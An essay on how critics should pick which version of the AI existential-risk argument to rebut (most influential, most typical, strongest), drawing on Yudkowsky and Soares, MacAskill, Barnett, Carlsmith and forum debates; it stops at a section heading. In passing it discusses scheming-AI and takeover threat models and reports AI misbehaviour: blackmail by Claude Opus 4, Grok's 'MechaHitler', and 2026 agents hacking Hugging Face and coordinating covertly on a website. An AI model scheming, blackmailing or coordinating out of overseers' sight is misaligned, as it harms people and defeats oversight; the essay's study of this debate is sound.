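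To outsiders, honest disagreement within a movement can look like sanewashing, which misleads people about what somebody else believes, or like a motte-and-bailey, which hides what the speaker is committed to. They look alike because in each case a critic attacks a bold claim and hears a modest one in reply.

### How to recognise honest disagreement

Critics should first check whether the same person makes both the extreme claim and the moderate one. If Yudkowsky says that everyone will die and MacAskill says that the risk is a few per cent, they disagree with each other, and neither has retreated from a strong claim to a weaker one. A critic who accuses "the AI safety movement" of a motte-and-bailey in this case is treating two people's views as one person's.

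Yudkowsky and Soares are more open to the motte-and-bailey charge, since they move between the book's title and its conditional version, as Shlegeris complained. But the conditional version is also hard to defend as a fallback, because it still implies that everyone would die, and Shlegeris himself doesn't fully accept it.

In a subtler case, Bensinger was defending a book about near-certain death when he replied to MacAskill that even a 10% chance of ruin would make the race indefensible. MacAskill objected that the book hadn't argued for a 10% chance. Bensinger's argument was a legitimate answer to MacAskill's policy, since he aimed to show that the race would be reckless even on optimistic assumptions. It would become a motte-and-bailey if someone later counted it as support for near-certainty, because a 10% risk is not evidence for a 95% risk.

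Dates also help, because a moderate who published the milder view before anyone attacked the bold one can't have invented it as a defence. Carlsmith's estimate of about 5%, for example, dates from 2021. In 2022, a reviewer of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* complained that the book underestimated the risk of AI takeover, so MacAskill was already known as a relative optimist. The reviewer also said he wasn't clear enough about his priorities, which makes Bensinger's confusion easier to understand.

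People can also become more moderate because a critic has persuaded them, and this test shouldn't count that against them. But someone who used to predict certain doom and now puts the risk at 10% should admit they changed their mind, not claim they always meant 10%.

A harder test is whether moderates correct pessimists in public when no critic is pressing them. MacAskill and Collier both did this in front of large audiences, even though it had some drawbacks for them. MacAskill noticed a feeling on Twitter that people worried about AI should unite instead of disagreeing, and he thought that was a bad direction to take. Others were gentler. In a comment on *The title is reasonable*, the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda rejected the book's title and thesis and called its authors unreasonably overconfident. But he didn't think they had committed "any great epistemic sin", and he expected the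 book to do more good than harm.

Honest disagreement comes closest to a motte-and-bailey when a moderate recommends a book whose thesis they reject. Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote *More reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, praised the book highly but said that its authors are overconfident and that he doesn't endorse their most extreme demand. He argues that eye-catching claims open a discussion in which others can reject the full claim and endorse a related one. He also thinks it reasonable for some people to make demands that are currently politically unthinkable while others ask for less.

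If disowning the bold claim works, the movement gets the attention that claim attracts, while its moderates defend only the modest one. The public can be misled even if no individual is dishonest. Mowshowitz avoids misleading his own readers by telling them where he disagrees. The danger is greater when someone recommends the book without saying that they reject its thesis, and mentions the disagreement only after a critic has refuted the thesis.

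A moderate who publicly corrects the pessimists may still have self-interested motives. Zach Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism and sits on the trust that helps to oversee Anthropic, wrote that the evidence for imminent existential risk was "far from airtight". Mowshowitz accused him of attacking the book because its message threatened effective altruism's respectability and access to donors. Even if that were true, critics would have reason to check Robinson's arguments more carefully, but not to attribute the pessimistic thesis to him.

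## The case for answering the most influential version

The pessimistic thesis can change what voters, donors and governments do even if moderates reject it. Critics therefore have a reason to answer the version of the case for AI risk that most influences what people believe and do, even when better versions exist.

The main argument for this standard is that a mistake can harm many people when many people believe it. Suppose thousands of people take a supplement because a bestselling book told them it cures cancer. A doctor should answer the book, even if a few researchers have a more careful hypothesis about one of the ingredients, because nobody is skipping chemotherapy because of the hypothesis. But the hypothesis may still be true even if the doctor refutes the book.

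The reviewer in Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* makes this argument about Yudkowsky. The reviewer grants that few people publicly endorse his most extreme proposals, but thinks his rhetoric has shaped the debate. The feared costs are that frightened people will hand a transformative technology to governments and established companies, and that some may turn to terrorism. (Yudkowsky and Soares do warn in a footnote that violence would not work.)

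MacAskill feared other harms. People who believe the book might neglect easier ways to reduce the risk, or give up because they think no government will ever agree to a ban lasting decades. They might also support putting AI development in so few hands that a small group could seize power. Even so, he was unsure whether Yudkowsky and Soares do more good or harm overall.

These harms are all predictions, and neither writer measured them. If the pessimists are right, complacency is the more harmful mistake. If critics should answer the most influential version of the argument, proponents should likewise answer the most influential sceptics.

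### Why Mechanize answered the book

Barnett and colleagues had two separate reasons for their choice: Yudkowsky is the community's "central figure", and the book is the nearest thing to a canonical text. Yudkowsky has a good claim to be a central figure, someone whom the others keep discussing. A canonical text is one they accept as a statement of their own views, and the book's claim to be that is much weaker, because several prominent moderates had rejected its thesis two months earlier. It could fall well short of being canonical even if no other text comes closer.

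Barnett and his colleagues call Yudkowsky and Soares's ideas a poor basis for public policy, but they don't make the argument about public costs themselves. A reader defending them on an effective altruism forum did, writing that such essays are necessary because so many people there and elsewhere believe Yudkowsky and Soares.

Yudkowsky and Soares predict that current training methods will produce AIs with alien preferences, and their online supplement lists six kinds of supporting cases, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4 and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and his colleagues first object that these are rare and distinctly human faults, so they count against the theory.

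Barnett and his colleagues also think nothing could prove the theory wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares treat a chatbot's friendliness as weak evidence about its motives, because its makers trained it to seem friendly. The critics answer that one could equally suspect a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office, since a poisoner might do that too.

Their third objection is to the analogy with evolution. Natural selection can change only an animal's genome, which contains nothing the animal learns during its life. Training adjusts every parameter in a neural network directly, so they think it is more like bringing up a child, and children raised to believe that lending at interest is wrong usually do believe it. One forum reader replied that developers have less control than this suggests, because they adjust the parameters by a simple rule that would itself fit into DNA.

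These objections weaken Carlsmith's argument much less than the book's. His argument requires AI systems that seek power in unintended ways, and human-like motives could lead an AI to do this, for example through blackmail, just as alien motives could. His premises are also easier to check, since one is a prediction of more than a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. MacAskill had already rejected the analogy with evolution.

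Barnett and his colleagues' point about correcting faults as AI improves also bears on moderates' estimates. Their evidence is that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI kept patching the problems it saw.

They support their case by observing that people "rarely, if ever" catch AIs plotting to kill everyone. Irwin (2026) reported in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that in 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face and turned a German website into a message board for each other. Neither hack was a plot to kill everyone, but they make it harder to find reassurance in how AIs behave today.

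Readers in the forum discussion argued about whether the essay should have answered a better form of the argument. The essay's defender conceded there that refuting Yudkowsky and Soares does not refute the AI safety community as a whole. Barnett and his colleagues therefore have a reply to anyone who condemns their work because of the book, but someone who thinks the work has a 10% chance of destroying the world can accept most of that reply and still object.

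### The funder who misheard MacAskill

The pessimists' version also affects how people understand other proponents. In his reply to Bensinger, MacAskill described urging someone the year before to start funding AI safety. This person took AI takeover very seriously and had enough money to double philanthropic spending on the field. MacAskill called the conversation "a total misfire" because the potential funder took "AI safety" to mean "stop AI development", thought that would never happen, and was annoyed by what seemed a dumb idea. MacAskill guessed that Yudkowsky's article in Time was a big factor.

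This is one side's account of one conversation, and its explanation is a guess. A commenter doubted that anyone who called stopping AI dumb could really take the risk seriously. Still, the account is an example of the harm that Scott Alexander thinks ordinary believers suffer when people treat an extreme example as representative of the whole group.

It also shows that a critic of the pessimists could help moderates. If the funder had read a reply to Yudkowsky that named him and mentioned that other researchers wanted different things, the conversation might have gone better, whereas a reply that called his plan "the AI safety agenda" would have added to the confusion.

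### Influential with whom?

Sales are the easiest measure of influence. The post *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list* reported that Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* ranked seventh among print and electronic nonfiction and eighth among hardcovers. One reader wondered what this meant, since the book had few reviews on Amazon. Press attention also suggests influence. The publisher's description on Apple Books cites best-of-2025 lists in the New Yorker and the Guardian, and the author note mentions Yudkowsky's place on Time's list of the 100 most influential people in AI.

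But people can buy a book, or even recommend it, without believing it. *No, Seriously, If Anyone Builds It, [Probably] Everyone Dies* collects early reactions. The journalist Matthew Yglesias recommended the book but did not find its odds of human survival credible. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, doubted that AI was on course to cause extinction but thought the proposals deserved serious consideration. Yoshua Bengio said that exploring these possibilities helps bring critical risks to light, which doesn't commit him to any probability of extinction.

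According to Reason, Sam Altman of OpenAI says that Yudkowsky got him interested in artificial general intelligence, and Yudkowsky and Soares write that DeepMind's founders met their first big funder at a MIRI event. If both accounts are right, Yudkowsky helped to start the AI race he now wants to stop. Refuting the pessimistic thesis would not reduce this kind of influence on AI companies, because the influence never depended on anyone accepting the thesis.

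The companies' leaders have endorsed a weaker claim. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat*, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a 2023 statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Both pessimists and moderates could sign that statement, and Amodei's own estimate of 10–25% is a moderate one.

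The American senator Bernie Sanders asks for something close to the pessimists' remedy but cites other people's reasons. In his February speech to the Senate, *Artificial Intelligence*, Sanders (2026) said Geoffrey Hinton had told him there was "a real chance" of humans losing control to AI. He also quoted Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on how fast the technology was changing. He did not name Yudkowsky or Soares, although he mentioned meeting unnamed "researchers in California", where MIRI is.

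In April, Sanders brought American and Chinese scientists to the Capitol. They were asked whether Hinton exaggerates when he gives a 10 to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity, according to a transcript in the newsletter Pekingnology. Broadband Breakfast reported that all four panellists thought such warnings were reasonable. One of them, Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, put the risk of civilisational collapse from unregulated AI much higher than 20%.

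Sanders then called for progress towards a treaty banning superintelligence, in a statement from his Senate office titled *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*. In September, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him as the first prominent American politician to want an outright ban. The bill he wrote with Representative Greg Casar would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI until a new federal department had set safety rules. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) said the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

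Even the bill's supporters gave different reasons. An engineer at Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. A safety researcher at OpenAI said only that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong. A critic who refuted the claim that catastrophe is nearly certain would not have answered the researcher's reason or Hinton's.

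Sanders chose three people to brief other senators privately that month: Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face breach. Stan (2026) noted in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that nobody from the big AI companies was due to speak.

By then a different warning had alarmed Congress. Jacob Coxon, who had quit Anthropic after four months and given up his shares, wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. Current Anthropic employees backed him, and dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action, according to Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. Coxon's claim is compatible with the moderate thesis because he wrote "could".

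Critics changed their target accordingly. Within a week, Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggested that the real reason for a slowdown might be how fast Anthropic and OpenAI were spending money. This argument about companies' motives does little to answer an employee who gave up a stake in one of them, but Wimbish and Dayen were answering the warning that lawmakers were reacting to. Ten months after Mechanize picked the book, a critic who wanted to influence Congress would have done better to start with Coxon.

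In Britain, the influential advice came from officials and company leaders. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) states that he had consulted the government's AI Security Institute, Amodei and Hassabis, and would consult Altman next. Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself in ways that people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling.

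The institute had told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Pessimists and moderates both believe this. Burnham did not predict near-certain death, and he proposed independent checks, openness about risks and prompt reports of incidents. A critic who wanted to change his mind would need to answer the institute's technical advice and could ignore the book.

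Which version is most influential depends on the audience, so the critic needs to specify one. Yudkowsky and Soares have a strong claim to being the most influential proponents among book buyers, and perhaps with MacAskill's funder. Hinton has a better claim than they do with Sanders, as does the AI Security Institute with Burnham.

### Attention and exaggeration

Critics can create the influence they say they are responding to, because each reply that treats Yudkowsky as the central figure gives the next critic another reason to do the same. The essay's defender on the forum saw this problem and thought many people would rather not reward Yudkowsky's contempt for his opponents with attention. But Yudkowsky and Soares already had the attention, so the defender thought replies were necessary.

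That answer is good for a bestseller, since one more essay will hardly make it more famous, but poor for an obscure blog post, since a well-known critic might supply most of its readers. Before replying, a critic can ask whether people would keep believing and acting on the claim if nobody answered it.

Another worry is that bold claims become prominent more easily, since "Everyone dies" makes a more striking title than "1% to 40%". If critics always choose the most prominent target, they will keep choosing pessimists, and moderates will learn to exaggerate to get a reply. Readers who know the debate mainly through its critics will also think proponents are more extreme than they are.

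Bold predictions don't always work, though. One senior House Democrat told Solender that Coxon was wrong, and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. Hinton, helped by his Nobel Prize, won Sanders's attention with a much lower estimate. Extreme claims may attract the public more than they persuade officials, but a handful of cases isn't enough to establish that.

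Critics can reduce both problems by briefly mentioning the people their reply doesn't address. For example, Barnett and his colleagues could have added a sentence saying that MacAskill and Collier also fear a takeover but reject the book's thesis.

### Is Yann LeCun a fair representative of the sceptics?

Anyone who finds this standard attractive can test it by applying it to sceptics about existential risk from AI. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is probably the best known of them, and some people already choose him for that reason. In one online discussion, a participant agreed that criticisms like his were unreasonable but called them representative of the debate, because LeCun is an influential AI expert and therefore "not cherry-picked".

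LeCun's fame shows that he isn't an obscure crank, but not that other sceptics agree with him. His published estimates of the risk are below 1% or even 0.01%, whereas Barnett has said only that his is below 20%. Proof that the risk was at least 5% would refute LeCun, but Barnett could accept it and still oppose a shutdown. Similarly, MacAskill could accept a refutation of Yudkowsky and still hold his own view.

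A proponent who wants to reach people who trust LeCun can fairly answer him, provided the proponent doesn't claim to have answered Barnett as well. Critics who let Yudkowsky represent every proponent because he is famous would have to let LeCun represent every sceptic. If Barnett's estimate is 10%, he would have good reason to object to LeCun representing him, because his figure would be at least a thousand times the lowest one attributed to LeCun.

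## The case for answering the most typical version

A critic who writes that "AI safety researchers think superintelligence will kill everyone" makes a claim about a community, and one famous member's opinion is poor evidence for it. To answer the most typical version, the critic needs to know what most members believe or, if their views fall along a scale, what the member in the middle believes.

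People rarely change their minds when a critic refutes reasons they never had, so a critic who wants to persuade a community has to find out its members' reasons. Answering the most typical version also gives proponents less incentive to exaggerate, because one person who doubles their p(doom) may get more attention but barely moves the median.

### Barnett's search for a typical text

Matthew Barnett tried to follow this standard almost two years before he and his Mechanize co-founders answered Yudkowsky and Soares. In *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?* (15 December 2023), he asked users of the Effective Altruism Forum for the best article or set of articles arguing that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is above 10%. He wanted to address the effective altruism community as a whole, and he knew many of its members already disagreed with Yudkowsky.

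Barnett first considered Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI. It seemed comprehensive, but Carlsmith had originally put the risk at only 5% by 2070, and Barnett worried that this made the report unrepresentative of people who think the risk is substantial. Carlsmith had since raised his estimate, but Barnett couldn't tell whether Carlsmith had encountered new arguments or come to find the old ones more convincing.

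The low figure is a weaker objection than it looks, because Carlsmith multiplies six probabilities and small changes to them compound. Raising five of them by 15% of their value, for example from 40% to 46%, doubles the result from 5% to 10%. Someone who puts the risk at 10% could therefore accept his argument almost exactly as he wrote it.

Forum users suggested very different texts:

- a series by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, on why this may be the most important century in history;
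- an overview of catastrophic AI risks by Dan Hendrycks, which covers many dangers but says little about probabilities;
- a list of the main sources of AI risk that various people had raised, from which Barnett could choose;
- Yudkowsky's *A List of Lethalities*, which Oliver Habryka said he often linked to, though he didn't consider it canonical;
- three pieces that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research considered fairly representative, although none was comprehensive.

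Others doubted that a representative text could exist. One person expected the search to disappoint Barnett because people disagreed too much about the threat to share a perspective. This person suggested debating one or two important proponents, or answering a single worldview such as Christiano's or Yudkowsky's. Another reader replied with Ngo's five clusters.

Three days after asking, Barnett provisionally chose two of Greenblatt's suggestions. One, by Ajeya Cotra, argues that the easiest path to transformative AI probably leads to an AI takeover unless people take specific countermeasures. The other, Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs*, examines whether AI systems will pretend to be aligned during training in order to gain power later. Barnett thought these came closest to a detailed case that researchers "still broadly feel comfortable endorsing". He also noted that Google DeepMind's safety team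 seemed to regard Cotra's account as the closest to its own.

He preferred not to answer *A List of Lethalities*, although he disagreed with it more strongly. He guessed that criticism of MIRI's views was already "relatively saturated", while the views of more mainstream researchers had received less.

Barnett had pointed out that neither of the chosen pieces fully made the case he had asked for. Cotra's conclusion depends on the absence of specific countermeasures, and Barnett thought it extremely likely that people would take some. His first impression of *Scheming AIs* was that it showed AIs might sometimes lie to get power, which is not enough to show that they would cause a catastrophe. He asked for a piece arguing that a catastrophe was still fairly likely despite normal precautions, but Greenblatt did not know of one.

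Greenblatt sketched the rest of the argument in a comment. First, powerful AIs are reasonably likely to scheme, and developers can't remove the scheming with current technology unless they catch an AI in the act. Second, these AIs will be able to take over, and will do so, before the technology improves enough. He admitted neither step was trivial and said Redwood might soon publish something supporting the second.

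Proponents, then, believed at least part of the typical argument but had not yet written it up properly. Similarly, one reader of *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* was worried about AI but thought that none of the ten arguments explained that worry very well. Refuting all ten would have given this reader little reason to worry less.

Barnett's search makes Mechanize's later complaint that there was "no standard argument" easier to understand. But he had already found two pieces he considered more representative of mainstream researchers than Yudkowsky's work. When he and his co-founders answered the book in 2025, they were responding to the camp he had earlier wanted to leave aside.

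### Choosing the population

A view can only be typical of a particular group, and the groups that critics write about differ a great deal. The median estimate was 5% among the machine-learning authors who answered Katja Grace's general question about extinction or disempowerment. It was 25% among the leaders at the 2026 summit, but they answered a broader question.

Machine-learning authors are a suitable group for a claim about "AI researchers" but less suitable for one about proponents, because many of them are not proponents. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2022 forecasting tournament that had the same problem. The median AI expert there put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants, perhaps including some of the experts, had not encountered the arguments before, and he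 imagined that an "AI expert" might be someone who makes robot arms.

Safety researchers know the arguments better, but many chose their work because they were already worried. Their median estimate is good evidence of what their field believes, but much weaker evidence of how large the risk is. Field's sample included both groups, so an average across the whole sample would describe neither well.

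Forum users are even harder to define, since anyone can join and a few people write most of the comments in many discussions. Barnett's question drew about a dozen answers from people who chose to reply. Greenblatt, whose suggestions he adopted, warned him later in the same discussion that his views were probably quite different from those of the median effective altruist who gives great weight to the far future, and that he didn't consider himself an effective altruist. By then they were discussing values and how long to delay AI, but the warning is still a reason to be careful about treating a helpful correspondent as a spokesman.

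The wording of a question can also determine its answer. Barnett asked for the case for a risk above 10%, which excludes proponents who put it at 5%. If a critic defines proponents as people who put the risk above 10%, their median estimate must also be above 10%, so presenting that median as a finding would be circular.

A critic also can't identify the typical view simply by asking proponents what their colleagues think. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that people in the 2022 tournament who argued strongly for AI risk overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of it, according to *Philip Eyrikson Tetlock*, the Wharton School's profile of a co-author who studies forecasting. People who spend their time with others who share their worries may mistake their own view for the typical one.

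### What a shared statement leaves out

A text that many proponents have signed is one candidate for the most typical version. The best-known example is the 2023 statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety organised it, and DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* quotes its single sentence in full.

The statement gives no probability, date, mechanism or remedy. According to its preamble, the organisers wanted to make it easier to talk about the most severe risks and to show how many experts and public figures took them seriously. Leaving these details out served both aims, because people who expected a sudden takeover and people who expected a slow loss of control could sign the same sentence. If the organisers had added an argument, they would probably have lost some signatures.

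The organisers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. This confirmed who signed, but not how they understood the statement. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed it and was surprised by headlines about extinction. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, he wrote that he doesn't think AI poses a risk of human extinction. He had understood the statement to mean that AI, like pandemics and nuclear war, was a risk people should take seriously without panicking.

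Schneier may be an unusual case, but he shows that a critic can't assume every signatory believes the statement's most prominent claim. The statement is good evidence against the claim that only a few eccentrics worry about AI, but it gives a critic very little argument to answer, because the signatories did not have to agree on one.

### When most people accept each premise but not the argument

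If proponents have not written down a typical argument, a critic might try to build one by asking them which premises they accept and keeping the popular ones. This can produce an argument that hardly anyone accepts.

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager studied the problem in courts, where it became known as the doctrinal paradox. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant owes money for breaking a contract. He owes it only if the contract was valid and he broke it. One judge thinks both are true, one thinks the contract was valid but he kept to it, and one thinks he broke its terms but it was never valid. A majority thinks the contract was valid and a majority thinks he broke it, but a majority also thinks he owes nothing.

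Greenblatt's two steps can produce the same result among three imaginary researchers:

| | A: Powerful AIs will scheme | B: If AIs scheme, they will take over before anyone can stop them | Accepts the argument from A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First researcher | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second researcher | Yes | No | No |
| Third researcher | No | Yes | No |
| **Number who accept** | **2 of 3** | **2 of 3** | **1 of 3** |

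A critic could truthfully report that most of these researchers accept A and that most accept B, but most of them do not expect a takeover by scheming AIs. The second and third researchers may still be proponents for a different reason, perhaps because they fear a gradual loss of control.

The gap between support for each premise and support for the whole argument can grow as the argument gets longer. Grace's outline of the basic case has five premises. If five researchers each rejected a different one, every premise would have 80% support, but nobody would accept the whole outline. A critic who attributed it to "AI safety researchers" would come close to attacking a hollow man.

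Averaging probabilities can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the first researcher gives A a 90% probability, and B a 90% probability if A is true. The second gives them 90% and 10%, and the third gives them 10% and 90%. The median for each premise is 90%, so a critic who multiplies the medians gets 81%. But the researchers' own probabilities for a takeover by this route are 81%, 9% and 9%. Their median is 9%, so the "typical" argument would give a probability nine times as high as the typical researcher's.

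Replacing majority voting with another rule won't remove the difficulty altogether. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that, roughly speaking, no rule can treat all people alike and all propositions alike and still always turn individuals' consistent opinions into a complete and consistent group opinion.

The paradox shows that this pattern of disagreement is possible, but not that it occurs among AI safety researchers. If two-thirds of a group accept A and two-thirds accept B, anywhere from one-third to two-thirds could accept both. Field found that worried answers tend to go together, which suggests that the overlap is often larger than the minimum. A critic needs to know how many individuals accept the whole combination, which percentages for separate premises don't show.

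### Answering several groups

A critic can avoid this problem by answering a few arguments that real people accept in full. One part of an essay might answer researchers who fear scheming AIs, and another might answer those who fear that competition will push humans out of the economy. The critic can then say which groups the essay answers and which it leaves out.

This takes more work, and a critic with limited space may treat each argument too briefly. People within each of Ngo's clusters also disagree, so the paradox can recur within a cluster if the critic assembles a typical view for it. It is safer to choose a particular text or person from each cluster and check how many of the others agree with it.

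### Letting proponents choose the target

Another option is to let proponents nominate or approve the version that the critic answers. Adversarial collaborations are similar in that people with opposing views choose a question together, explain their views to each other and look for evidence that would change their minds.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration on AI risk in April and May 2023. Some readers of its 2022 tournament had complained that it lacked experts who could make a compelling case for the risk. For the new project, Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI, starting with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. They also recruited 11 sceptics, including nine "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records. The sceptics read Karnofsky's series, which a user had also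 recommended to Barnett, and other material suggested by Open Philanthropy's staff.

Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the organisers asked them to summarise each other's views. At the end, the two groups made similar lists of the best arguments on both sides, which suggests that each understood the other fairly well. But the sceptics were much more likely than the concerned participants to list, as one of the best arguments for concern, that people should be very cautious about extreme dangers, even unlikely ones. A sceptic working alone might have written an essay against that argument without addressing what most of the concerned participants considered their best reasons.

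The project also found that the concerned group would learn most from questions about alignment and alignment research, and the sceptics from evidence of lethal technologies or of AIs seeking power harmfully. AI's short-term economic effects, which people often argue about, seemed unlikely to change many minds in either group.

Nomination still did not produce one typical view. The organisers expected the concerned participants to put the risk above 10%, but those participants' first estimates ranged from 4% to 65%. The least worried of them, at 4%, was closer to the most worried sceptic, at 3%, than to most of the concerned group. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues, 2024), which summarises the project, says that the two groups "are not monoliths" and leaves it to later research to identify the schools of thought within each.

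The choice of nominators matters too. Open Philanthropy's staff have their own views about AI risk, and MIRI's staff would probably have suggested different people and reading. The organisers also wanted participants who could explain their concerns clearly. That was sensible for a debate, but people who argue unusually well may also hold better versions of the argument than the typical proponent does.

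Even if a study chooses its participants fairly, its results can mislead if its question leaves out what they fear. The study counted only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive in a working economy would not count, however little control they had. In a comment on the summary, Greenblatt called the focus on extinction "confusing and possibly misleading". He thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes from AI in general.

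After eight weeks, the concerned group's median had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI after GPT-4. A 2025 paper by Rosenberg and colleagues covers two such studies and reports that neither side changed its long-term estimates.

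This stubbornness also occurs outside AI, but it isn't universal. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Clark and Tetlock (2025) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars who had completed adversarial collaborations on various subjects. About a third reported that someone had changed their beliefs, about a quarter reported no change, and the rest gave more complicated answers. The sample did not include scholars who had abandoned a collaboration, who might have been less positive.

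For a critic choosing a target, the main benefit is that participants can learn what their opponents believe, even if nobody changes their mind. But the results go out of date. The 2023 estimates date from the weeks after GPT-4's release and are poor evidence of what a typical proponent thinks in late 2026.

Few critics can organise a project on which the median sceptic spent 80 hours. But a critic can send a one-page summary of the argument to proponents from several clusters and ask each which premises they accept, whether they accept the whole argument, and what it leaves out. The critic can then publish the number who accept the whole argument, which avoids the doctrinal paradox. It is best to ask proponents before showing them any objections, because those who know which points the critic will attack may approve only the mildest wording.

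## The case for answering the strongest version

Suppose proponents from every cluster approve a critic's summary of their argument, and the critic then refutes it. Someone could still have a better argument that most of them have never heard. If that argument is sound, AI may be as dangerous as they fear, and the critic has shown only that they fear it for bad reasons. To find out whether the danger is real, the critic has to answer the version that is hardest to refute.

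### Mill's two demands

John Stuart Mill gave the classic defence of this standard in chapter 2 of *On Liberty* (1859), where he wrote, "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that." He made an exception for geometry, where all the arguments are on one side. But in politics, morals and even natural science, he argued, the same facts can be explained in more than one way. People who believe that the Earth goes round the Sun don't understand their own reasons until they know why the opposite theory fails. Mill thought that anyone who can't answer the other side should suspend judgement.

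Mill set two conditions for learning the other side's case. People should hear the arguments from those who believe them and "do their very utmost for them", because a teacher who presents an argument along with its refutation is unlikely to do it justice. They should also know the arguments in their "most plausible and persuasive form".

These conditions usually go together, since believers have the most reason to improve their case. But they conflict when the most plausible version has no believer. For example, an outsider may notice that an argument would be harder to refute without a premise its proponents insist on. Critics must then choose whether to answer the argument as its proponents make it or the stronger version that nobody holds. Mill said that if an important truth has no opponents, people should imagine some and give them the best arguments a devil's advocate could find. This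 advice doesn't cover cases where real opponents exist but argue less well than imaginary ones would.

Critics have good reason to address the best argument even if nobody holds it. People make bad arguments for true claims as well as false ones, so refuting a bad argument is almost no evidence that its conclusion is false. If someone quits smoking because of a horoscope, refuting astrology doesn't show that smoking is safe. Only refuting the best argument removes the main reason to believe the conclusion.

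Even if the strongest argument for AI existential risk fails, the conclusion may be true. Several weaker arguments may survive and together support it, or someone may find a better one later. The failure is stronger evidence against the conclusion if many capable people have spent years looking for a good argument, because they would probably have found one by now if it existed.

### Tristan and Bouchard

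Two readers argued about this in the comments on the forum copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay. One of them, Tristan, found Yudkowsky and Soares's overall case fairly convincing but thought their book argued it poorly. The essay attacks the book's claim that AIs will have "alien" preferences. Tristan considered that claim a red herring, because humans also want different things from one another, and a single superintelligent human would be dangerous too, probably out of selfishness. Tristan wished Barnett and his co-founders had strengthened the argument before refuting it.

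Yarrow Bouchard, who defended the essay, asked what the better version was. Tristan gave one that appears in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, among other places:

1. A superintelligence that optimises for anything short of humanity's full collective preferences would be disastrous.
2. Nobody can define those preferences.
3. So building a superintelligence will lead to disaster.

This version of the argument requires only that an AI's preferences differ from ours. Tristan thought critics could find the best form of an argument by reading several texts, as academics often do. Answering the book alone would have been fine in a book review, but Barnett and his co-founders had complained that there was no standard argument, and Tristan took that as a reason to read more than one text.

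Bouchard replied that scholars compare versions of an argument when they study Aristotle, but seldom do so for living writers who have just published a careful statement of their views. Bouchard also thought Tristan had replaced Yudkowsky and Soares's argument with a new one. Their case depends on alien preferences, so they would almost certainly reject a version that leaves those out. Bouchard encouraged Tristan to publish the new argument so people could judge it separately.

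By the end, Tristan and Bouchard agreed that not every argument for AI doom depends on alien preferences, and that Yudkowsky and Soares don't represent the whole AI safety community. But Tristan still read the essay as a reply to the general case for doom, while Bouchard read it as a reply only to Yudkowsky and Soares. Both readings have some support in the essay, which begins with the founders' critics in general and then deals almost entirely with the book.

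Bouchard is right that a critic shouldn't attribute an argument to people who would reject it, since that would create an iron man. But as Tristan points out, refuting the alien-preferences premise doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous, because the danger may not depend on it.

Tristan's version isn't clearly stronger, though. It replaces one bold premise with another, that anything short of our full preferences would be disastrous. Grace had already objected that nobody knows how close an AI's values would need to be to ours. Another commenter argued that a superintelligent human would be a worry only if that person had much more power than everyone else combined, and put the chance of any human or AI agent reaching that position within ten years at less than 0.001%. Someone replied that such confidence was "pretty wild".

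Tristan also admitted not knowing AI safety well enough to give the best version of the argument. This is a practical problem with the standard, because a critic could refute every written argument and still be told that the strongest one is somewhere else.

### Carlsmith's report as a target

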